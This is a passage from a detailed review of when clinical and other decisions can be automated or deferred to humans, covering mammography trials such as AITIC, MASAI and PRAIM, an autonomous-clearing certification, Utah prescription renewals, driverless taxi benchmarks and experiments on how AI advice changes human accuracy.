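| 2 | 62.5% | 64.2% | −0.2 points |
| 3 | 62.7% | 67.7% | −0.5 points |
| 4 | 67.9% | 70.8% | −1.3 points |
| 5 | 69.1% | 71.7% | −1.0 point |

The study counted this as a real improvement for programs 1 to 3, with 5% to 15% fewer false positives. It found no overall gain for programs 4 and 5, the most accurate, because sensitivity fell by more than specificity rose.

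The researchers then checked whether a better rule could have helped programs 4 and 5. They let the system learn from the test answers, which gave it an unfair advantage, and defer in up to ten separate score ranges. It still barely improved on the two programs. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. The check covers only rules based on the program's score, so a rule that also used the image or the patient's age might still identify cases where radiologists do better.

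Even where CoDoC helped, it required several human readings for each unnecessary laboratory test avoided. With program 1, it required one reading for every 2.9 people and avoided fewer than 3 unnecessary tests per 100 people, which is at least 12 readings per test avoided. With program 3, the figure is at least 5. If a radiologist's reading costs more than a fifth as much as an unnecessary laboratory test, the cost version of the comparison rule favours letting even program 3 decide every case.

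### Combining the two judgements instead

Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, combined the model and the radiologist instead of choosing between them. They organised a competition with 126 teams and entered the scores of the eight best algorithms into a logistic regression, along with the radiologist's decision, coded as 1 if the radiologist had recalled the woman and 0 if not. They tested it on data from 25,657 American women, 283 of whom had cancer within a year, and 68,008 Swedish women, 780 of whom did.

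The table gives the share of healthy women cleared when every method has the same sensitivity as the human reader in that column.

| Method | US radiologist | Swedish first reader | Swedish double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 90.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Eight algorithms combined | 76.1% | 92.5% | Not given |
| Algorithms and human combined | 92.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

The algorithms were far less accurate than radiologists, but adding them to a single radiologist's decision reduced false alarms from 95 to 80 per 1,000 healthy women in the United States and from 33 to 15 in Sweden. Adding them to double reading brought no improvement. Schaffter and colleagues suggest this was because the formula had learned how much weight to give one radiologist's decision, and so gave too little weight to the joint decision of two.

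A radiologist read every mammogram in this design, so it saved no work. But a formula of this kind is equivalent to a rule with two thresholds. It adds a fixed amount to a woman's score from the algorithms if the radiologist recalled her, and recalls her if the total passes a cut-off. When the algorithms' score is very low, the added amount is too small to change the result, so the formula clears her whatever the radiologist decided. It also recalls any woman whose score passes the cut-off without the added amount. The radiologist's decision matters only for scores in between, as in Leibig and colleagues' system.

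The clinic could therefore have skipped the readings outside the middle range and made the same decisions. This fits the earlier argument that combining a plain yes-or-no verdict with a model's output cannot normally beat choosing between them case by case. The paper does not report how many readings the clinic could have skipped.

### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

In a Dutch study, Sarah Verboom and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty separately from its estimate of the chance of cancer. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes their test on 41,469 screening examinations from Utrecht, with half used to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The model decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and otherwise two radiologists read the examination as usual.

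The model decided 38% of examinations and would have made 19% of the recall decisions alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The strategy therefore saved work at about the same accuracy, whereas CoDoC's rule aimed to improve accuracy as well. The model ranked cancers above healthy examinations better when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87), but even when it was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, slightly below the 88.9% of double reading. The model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so they would get human readers more often than other women.

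Many simulations of learning to defer use artificial experts, and *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) suggests that this can make the method look better than it is. The study used 324 chest X-rays in which real radiologists had judged whether each of 14 findings was present, both with and without a model's advice. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers pooled their answers into one average reader. The model was right 92.0% of the time and the pooled radiologists 91.9%. A system that learned to choose between them was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the model alone.

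On two larger datasets, the team simulated the model's answers by altering correct ones at random, with a different error rate for each finding. There the same kind of system reached 95.0% and 95.3%, clearly above both the model and the humans. Fixed error rates for each finding give a deferral system a simple pattern to learn. The real X-rays may not have had such a pattern, or 324 may have been too few to reveal it.

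Sun and colleagues also added a third option, sending the case to a radiologist who sees the model's advice. Accuracy on the real X-rays rose to 97.5%, although advised radiologists were right only 92.3% of the time when they decided every case. This increase is hard to explain. One version reached 97.5% using only the name of the finding, so it could only pick one of the three options per finding. In the simulated datasets, built to resemble the real one, advised radiologists fell between the model and unadvised radiologists in accuracy on all but one or two of the 14 findings. If that also holds for the real data, the third option would have to be nearly 40 points better than the other two on each of two findings to add 5.5 points overall. Either the two-option system failed to learn which option was better for each finding, or the 97.5% is too high.

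### How people would decide under the new division

In their 2023 summary of CoDoC, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" because nobody used the system in a clinic. The other simulations here are also theoretical. They reuse decisions people made when they read every case without the model, and assume those people would decide the same way once the model decided some of the cases.

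The change in the mix of cases could be large. In the Norwegian data, screening found a cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 examinations. If the model cleared the safest 70% and radiologists read the rest, they would see about 19 of these cancers per 1,000 examinations. If the model also decided the most suspicious 3%, they would see fewer than 4 per 1,000, assuming that no examination was in both groups. Radiologists might recall women more readily when cancers are three times as common, and might miss more cancers when they are rarer. A simulation can't show either effect because it reuses the decisions radiologists made with the original mix of cases.

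Readers may also behave differently when their role changes. The German and English radiologists knew that a colleague would read the same images. Without that safeguard, they might read more carefully or recall more women out of caution. A shorter list could leave them less tired, or more tired if all the easy cases have been removed. Methods that allow for fatigue, such as those in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and in the work of Mou and colleagues, still need data from people working under the new division of work.

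The savings are uncertain for a similar reason. Simulations measure how many readings are saved, not how much time, and the cases left for humans probably take longer than average. If the 38% of examinations that the Dutch model decided took half as long to read as the others, removing them would save only about 23% of the radiologists' time. Verboom proposes measuring the time saved in a prospective trial, which follows new patients under the new system.

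## Trials and systems already deciding alone

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested partial automation on new patients. It applied both standard double reading and a partly automated strategy to the same 31,301 women, who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

### The Córdoba trial

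OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the two strategies. In the standard one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's support. Readers were assigned at random and did not know the results of the other readings, according to an interim report in the European Society of Radiology's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in breast imaging* (2024).

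The standard strategy covered every woman, so two radiologists still read each examination that the program cleared. The trial could therefore count the cancers that automation would have missed.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 1,501 | 1,723 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

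The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%, which exceeded the 5% limit in the trial's plan. It detected 30 more cancers and caused 192 more false alarms, about six for each additional cancer.

These totals combine the effect of automating the low-risk examinations with the effect of AI support on the others, but the two can be separated using the following figures. The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Of these, 24 were found only by standard reading, including 11 in examinations that the program had cleared, and 54 were found only by the AI strategy.

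| Transpara score | Examinations | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (automated) | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 (read with AI support) | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |

Automation reduced the number of cancers detected by 11, and AI-supported reading of the remaining examinations increased it by 41. The net gain therefore came from changing how radiologists read those examinations, and the trial gives no evidence that automation improves detection.

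*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 11 cancers missed with the program with 54 missed without it. The comparison omits 13 other cancers that the AI strategy missed, which the program had passed to radiologists, who then cleared them. The company also reports that only one of the two standard readers had caught 91% of the missed cancers (consistent with ten of the 11). A single reader would probably have missed about half of those.

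Nine of the 11 cancers that automation missed were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at several angles. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy removed 65.5% of readings for tomosynthesis and 62.1% for ordinary digital mammography, or about 9,150 and 10,760 examinations. Automation missed about 1 cancer per 1,000 automated tomosynthesis examinations and 0.2 per 1,000 automated mammograms. The program may be worse at tomosynthesis, or radiologists may be better at it. Either would weaken the case for automating tomosynthesis readings, although 11 cancers are too few to measure the difference well.

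Nearly all the strategy's net gain came from ordinary mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. Both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

### Where the readings did most good

The 11 cancers in the automated group had taken 39,834 human readings to find, about 3,600 per cancer. Second readings of higher-risk examinations found cancers much more often. According to a second analysis of the trial, in the European Society of Radiology's *Exploring the role of artificial intelligence in breast imaging*, the AI strategy would have found 190 cancers instead of 228 if only one radiologist had read each of the 11,384 higher-risk examinations. The second reading therefore found 38 more cancers, one for every 300 readings.

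Raghu and colleagues proposed reallocating effort in this way. A clinic with too few radiologists to do both would find far more cancers by keeping the second reading of higher-risk examinations than by keeping both readings of low-risk ones.

The single-reading version could also be used as a strategy on its own. It would have needed 82% fewer readings than standard double reading, raised 411 fewer false alarms, and found 8 fewer cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in the simulations, the radiologists knew that a colleague would read the same images.

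The trial's team chose the low-risk group by setting a fixed cut-off in advance so that about 70% of examinations would fall below it, not by comparing human and model errors. The trial's registration, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, gives the aim of reducing the workload by more than half. A case-by-case comparison of errors might have set a different cut-off for tomosynthesis, or sent some examinations with a score of 7 to radiologists.

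The mix of cases changed as much as the simulations suggested. Under the AI strategy, radiologists found cancer in 20 per 1,000 of the examinations they read, three times the usual rate, and recalled 15% of the women in this group. Both figures reflect the group's higher risk, but the radiologists could also see the program's marks on the images. The trial cannot separate the effect of those marks from the effect of reading a list with more cancers in it.

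Recalls may not rise in other programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the recall rate fell by 20% after a Danish programme introduced AI and hardly changed in two of the largest studies. It attributes such differences to the choice of threshold and to how programmes settle disagreements. In Córdoba, the two readers did not meet to reach a consensus.

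### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence about missed cancers, but it did not automate any decisions. The trial randomly assigned over 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the journal's summary of the final results. In the AI group, one radiologist read low-risk examinations and two read high-risk ones, with suspicious areas highlighted. In an earlier analysis, this reduced readings by 44%.

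| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Random assignment to separate groups made it possible to compare interval cancers. In Córdoba, every woman was screened under both strategies, so any later cancer in a woman neither had recalled was a miss for both. Such cancers do not affect the difference between the strategies, but they also cannot show whether finding more cancers at screening leads to fewer afterwards.

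MASAI recorded 82 interval cancers against 93, a 12% reduction that the summary attributes to AI. With these counts, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 35% to an increase of about 18%. The trial did establish that the interval cancer rate was non-inferior (Contemporary OB/GYN, *Trial shows higher sensitivity with AI-supported breast cancer screening*, 2026), meaning that the data ruled out an increase larger than the trial's preset limit.

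Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screen or later, and some might never have caused harm. When errors are counted, a recall is treated as correct if a biopsy confirms cancer, even if the woman would have been better off without the diagnosis. The same concern applies in Córdoba, where the AI strategy found 35% more cancers that had not spread beyond their original site and 10% more invasive ones.

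MASAI supports replacing two readings of a low-risk examination with one AI-supported reading, but it provides no evidence about removing the remaining radiologist's reading. Jessie Gommers, its first author, said that the study did not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still had to read each examination.

The trial's data could still help estimate human error case by case. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to run the model on the control group's examinations. Radiologists read those without AI, so the results would show how often they miss cancers and raise false alarms at each level of the model's score.

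### PRAIM: what radiologists find in examinations tagged normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara's software was a later version of the system that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Its safety net, which warned radiologists against clearing suspicious examinations, covered the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. Two radiologists read every examination, including those tagged normal.

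Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, which distorted the comparison. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so suspicious examinations were more common in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. After the correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 and 38.3 women per 1,000. The groups could still differ in other ways because the study did not assign women to them at random.

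The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of those in the AI group. As in Córdoba, the extra cancers came from AI support on suspicious examinations. To estimate the effect of automation, the team recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The increase in detection shrank slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls fell to 32.6 per 1,000.

The underlying counts can be used to test the comparison rule directly on these examinations. When radiologists recall a woman whose examination the model tagged normal, either the radiologists or the model is wrong, and further tests show which.

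| Examinations tagged normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 94 | 45 |

In the last column, the radiologists were right about 25 women and wrong about 1,137. If all errors have equal weight, the model's error is far lower and it should decide these examinations. Radiologists should keep them only if a missed cancer does more than 45 times as much harm as a false alarm, and counting their time would raise that threshold. They did about 8,600 readings for each of the 25 cancers found. At 39 seconds per reading, the average for examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, that is about 93 hours of work per cancer.

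With the AI viewer, the threshold rises to 94 false alarms per cancer because radiologists found fewer cancers in these examinations, 0.13 per 1,000 instead of 0.23. They may have overlooked faint cancers after seeing the normal tag. The examinations or the radiologists may also have differed between the groups, and the gap is only just larger than chance would usually produce. If the tag did make radiologists less careful, the case for automation looks stronger when the model is compared with a radiologist who sees the tag than with one who does not, although the model's error is the same.

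Examinations just below the cut-off probably contain more cancers than those with the lowest scores, but an average over the whole group does not show this. A programme might therefore be right to automate the group as a whole and still do better with a lower cut-off. The rule would require these counts for each band of scores.

PRAIM also measured reading time, which the simulations could not. Examinations tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, and the others took 67 seconds. In the AI group, automating the 59% of examinations tagged normal would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

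In Córdoba, automation would have lost 0.2 cancers per 1,000 cleared two-dimensional mammograms, close to the 0.23 per 1,000 that unaided German radiologists found in examinations tagged normal. The two studies used different programs, so their agreement supports the general approach for two-dimensional images more than it supports either product, and it doesn't show that the approach is safe for tomosynthesis.

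### A certificate to clear mammograms without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026 Vara announced that it had received European certification for a system that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The company calls it the first breast AI certified anywhere for this use (press release carried in VI Partners, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*, 2026). Transpara, the program in the Córdoba trial, does not have such approval, and its maker, ScreenPoint, describes autonomous use as investigational.

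The certificate covers only organised population screening. The software may report examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read every other examination. It cannot recall a woman on its own. National guidelines determine whether a programme may use the software, and Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

The press release cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous triage, and that Vara had not named the body that assessed the system. Vara funded PRAIM, according to MedTech Dive.

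The objection is correct about how radiologists used the software in PRAIM, but the study is still relevant. Two radiologists read each of the 262,055 examinations tagged normal and found 45 cancers, or about 1 in 5,800 examinations. There would be no such count if the software had cleared those examinations alone. PRAIM's larger gap is that it has no data on how radiologists read the remaining examinations once the normal ones are removed, or on what happens if a programme uses the certificate's minimum of one reader. In Córdoba, a second reader of the higher-risk examinations found 38 of the 228 cancers.

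Published descriptions suggest that Vara's cut-off is a fixed safety threshold. In an earlier simulation, Vara set it so that 98% of cancers found at screening would score above it. In PRAIM, the company calibrated the software to tag about 60% of examinations as normal, and the software tagged 25 of the 1,202 cancers in the control group (2.1%) as normal. Neither target depends on how often radiologists would be wrong about the same examinations, so the software would clear the same women whether a programme's readers raise many false alarms or few.

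Vara credits the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON. ATMON sets each site's cut-off and tracks changes in mammography equipment, the system's technical condition, daily signs of its performance, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every examination. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues had called for similar safeguards, including automatic checks of image quality.

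Such monitoring should quickly catch a fault that changes the scores of many women, for example after a site buys a new scanner. An increase in missed cancers is much harder to detect. The median site in PRAIM screened about 24,000 women a year and found about 150 cancers. The software would clear about 13,600 of these women, including about three with a cancer that radiologists would have found. If that number doubled, the site's total would fall by about 2%, but the total typically varies by about 8% from year to year by chance.

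Having radiologists read a random tenth of the cleared examinations would not solve this at a single site, because a cancer they could find would appear in the sample only once every three years. Pooling sites would help. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If all the sites using it automated, a tenth of the cleared examinations would contain about 40 such cancers a year, enough to reveal a doubling in their number. Neither the press release nor the company's longer post mentions such random human readings.

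Autonomous diagnosis began earlier in eye care. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken in primary care and needs no clinician to interpret the result. Its main trial, by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, also used fixed thresholds, requiring a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The system reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The trial compared the system with a specialist reading centre's assessments and did not measure the error of the doctors who would otherwise have examined the patients.

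### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a programme that lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The programme covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs for pain and attention deficit disorder. The software asks the patient questions before deciding, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acts alone in that class.

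As its main human benchmark, the company told the state that its software's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. If matching plans are either both right or both wrong, the error rates of the software and the clinicians can differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, but the figure does not show how high either rate is. For example, if the clinicians were wrong in 5% of cases, the software was wrong in between 4.2% and 5.8%.

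The cases were also the wrong kind for judging renewals, because urgent care involves diagnosing and treating a new problem, whereas a renewal mostly requires noticing a reason to stop or change a medicine the patient already takes. Two doctors who renew every request would agree with each other and miss every patient who should stop. To apply the comparison rule, the state would need to know how often doctors miss such patients in ordinary practice.

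The 250 reviewed renewals are closer to the real task, but they provide only a rough check. Even if doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. Renewals for a whole class of medicine are automated after a fixed number of reviews. Sending uncertain cases to a doctor resembles Chow's rule, because it ignores whether the doctor would do better. Utah's other 2026 programme, for acne prescribing, raises the same question about benchmarks, because doctors can reasonably choose different treatments for the same skin, so a mismatch need not be an error.

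### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a clear example of an average comparison. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The human rate comes from police records and estimates of miles driven, and needs several adjustments:

- The benchmark covers ordinary vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where the taxis drove.
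- Within each city, streets where the taxis drive more often get more weight, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.
- Police never hear about many human crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Correcting for this raises the human rate by 47% for injury crashes and multiplies it by 2.5 for property damage.

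Over 96 million miles up to June 2025, Waymo reported that its taxis had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark and 80% fewer with any injury. The 80% figure includes a correction for unreported human crashes, but the reduction would still be about 71% without it. For crashes with only property damage, the correction is large enough to reverse the result. A taxi fleet with twice the police-reported human crash rate would have a rate 20% below the corrected human one.

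## Experiments on how human error changes when a model is present

A clinic usually estimates the human's expected error, H(x), from decisions people made before it automated anything. Automation then changes the conditions those people work under. They may see the model's advice, they get a different mix of cases, and they may have more or less time for each one. They may also get out of practice. Any of these changes can make the earlier estimate of H(x) wrong.

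### What advice has to do to reduce error

A clinic that can show its doctors the model's advice has three errors to compare: the model's, the doctor's without advice and the doctor's with advice. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a simple formula for the last. If clinicians follow the model with probability R and otherwise use their own judgement, then:

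> error with advice = R × M + (1 − R) × H

This is a weighted average of the two errors, so it cannot be lower than both. In the 100-case example, a doctor who follows the model half the time gets 11.5% of the hard cases wrong, compared with 8% without advice. On the easy cases, the doctor's error falls from 3% to 2%, which is still higher than the model's 1%.

The formula assumes that clinicians follow right and wrong advice equally often. They can do better than it predicts if they can tell the two apart. If the model's and the doctor's errors are independent, the model is right and the doctor wrong on 6.8% of the hard cases, and the doctor is right and the model wrong on 13.8%. Advice therefore lowers the doctor's error on hard cases only if the doctor is more than twice as likely to accept a helpful correction as a harmful one. On the easy cases most corrections are helpful, but even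 a doctor who rejected every harmful one would have to accept more than two-thirds of the helpful ones to make fewer errors than the model.

Tajima describes an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds. Correct recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect ones reduced accuracy.

### Radiologists with a model's predictions

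*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's predictions help professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The August 2026 version covers 227 radiologists and a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the model's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and gives a probability for each possible finding. For the reference standard, five experienced chest radiologists gave their probabilities, and a finding counted as present if the average was above 50%.

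The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the model's prediction and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the predictions, their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the model's, but on average they were no more accurate. By contrast, the clinical history reduced their average distance from the reference standard by 4%.

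The average hides two opposite effects. Advice helped when the model was nearly certain that a finding was absent and did harm when the model was unsure. To explain this, the team estimated how radiologists combine the two judgements:

> log-odds with advice = 0.26 × model's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without advice

The model's evidence is the difference between its log-odds for this patient and those for an average patient. The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists relied on the model's evidence much less than on their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

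Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist estimates one patient's chance of having it at 10%, and the model's estimate is 40%. According to the formula, the radiologist's estimate will rise to about 17%. But if the model's estimate reflects only a shadow the radiologist had already considered, the radiologist's estimate should have stayed at 10%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also identifies this kind of overlap, and people's failure to allow for it, as central to whether advice helps.

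Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the model, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the model's prediction should decide at each level of the model's probability. They priced a reading at $10 and counted a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the model's prediction. They concluded that cases should go either to the model or to a radiologist, and rarely to both.

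This supports using the unadvised radiologist as the human comparator, provided the clinic withholds the advice on deferred cases. That comparator is an average across radiologists, and about 48% of them did better with advice. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. The panel that set the reference standard may also have made mistakes.

### Other tasks and newer models

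*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

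| Combination compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

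These results support comparing the model with an average person who has seen its advice. Where the AI was better than people alone, it was usually also better than people with advice, so either comparison favours automation. Where people alone were better than the AI, a clinic that measured only their error without advice would be right to leave the decision with them, but could miss a further gain from giving them the advice. However, the figures are averages over whole tasks, so they are weak evidence about individual cases. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two alone was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

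*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested dividing decisions between people and a model case by case. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of a web search. In the first stage they also saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, of the probability that each statement was true. When the model was confident, participants were right less often than they would have been by following it. They also put less effort into those statements, though this had little effect on their accuracy.

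In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The most accurate arrangement automated the statements on which the model was confident and showed people the model's probability for the rest. Hiding that probability made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Advice from the model clearly helped only when people had to decide every statement. The model was compared with an average layperson.

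The team also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best division of statements between people and the model would still send people a substantial share, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. It would be negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything.

A model's advice can raise people's accuracy on one task and lower it on another. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) used existing data to compare people's accuracy with and without advice. Advice lowered accuracy at spotting fraudulent emails from about 79% to 76%. On blurred pictures, where the advice was a short list of possible labels, it raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. Their system estimates human error separately with and without advice and shows the advice only where it predicts a benefit. On the emails, the system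 raised accuracy to about 81% by showing advice in at most 30% of cases.

They then ran two user studies with 545 people. On emails, participants who received advice when the system chose were right 82% of the time, about the same as the 83% for those who decided when to ask. People followed advice on 96% of the selected emails when they had asked for it, but on 85% when they had not. If the model's answer had been the final decision whenever the system showed it, accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. The model was therefore more accurate on those emails than the people who saw its advice, and the comparison rule would automate them. A clinic choosing among several experts would need such estimates for each, because the best expert for a case can change once advice is taken into account, as Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional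 Advice*.

### Learning when the advice is wrong

People might use advice better once they have seen how often it is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included any feedback.

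Without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17 standard deviations. With feedback they did better by 0.12, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain these results. Berger and colleagues also point out that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, which is a particular problem in breast screening.

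Even immediate feedback may not be enough. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and saw at once whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct rating for both groups was 50.

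| AI label | Patients treated | Expected recoveries out of 30 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 89% | 19.4 | 69.5 |
| Less sensitive | 56% | 14.4 | 51.0 |

The physicians may have missed the mistake because they gave the drug to more of the patients labelled sensitive. Given the treatment rates, more of those patients would be expected to recover, which would have made the label look correct. On average, the physicians left only about three of these 30 patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and physicians did not notice that either.

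Doctors with real patients would have symptoms, test results and medical knowledge to check a label against. The experiment had no group without labels, so it doesn't provide a doctor's error rate with or without advice. But it is evidence against assuming that doctors who see the results of their decisions will correct bad advice. The feedback has to include cases where they went against the advice. A clinic could arrange this by having doctors decide a random sample of cases before seeing the model's output.

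### A different mix of cases

If a clinic automates the easy cases in the 100-case example, its doctors' average error doubles from 4% to 8% because the average now covers only hard cases, even though the doctors are no worse at the job. To find out whether automation has affected the doctors, the clinic has to compare their error on the same kind of case before and after.

People may also decide the same case differently when the cases around it change. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching images for targets missed a much larger share of them when only 1% or 2% of the images contained one than when half did. People became less willing to report a target, which increases misses and reduces false alarms, but their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart did not change.

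Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar pattern among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, in which half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Since the second reading was a test, some of the improvement may have come from extra care.

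The direction of the effect depends on which cases the model takes. In the Norwegian simulation, if the model cleared the safest examinations, the share of cancers on the radiologists' list would triple, so the radiologists would probably miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms for the same images. If the model also took the most suspicious examinations, cancers would be rarer on the list than before, and the errors would shift the other way. Both changes in the share of cancers are far smaller than the difference between normal screening and a session where half the women have cancer, so the effects should be smaller too.

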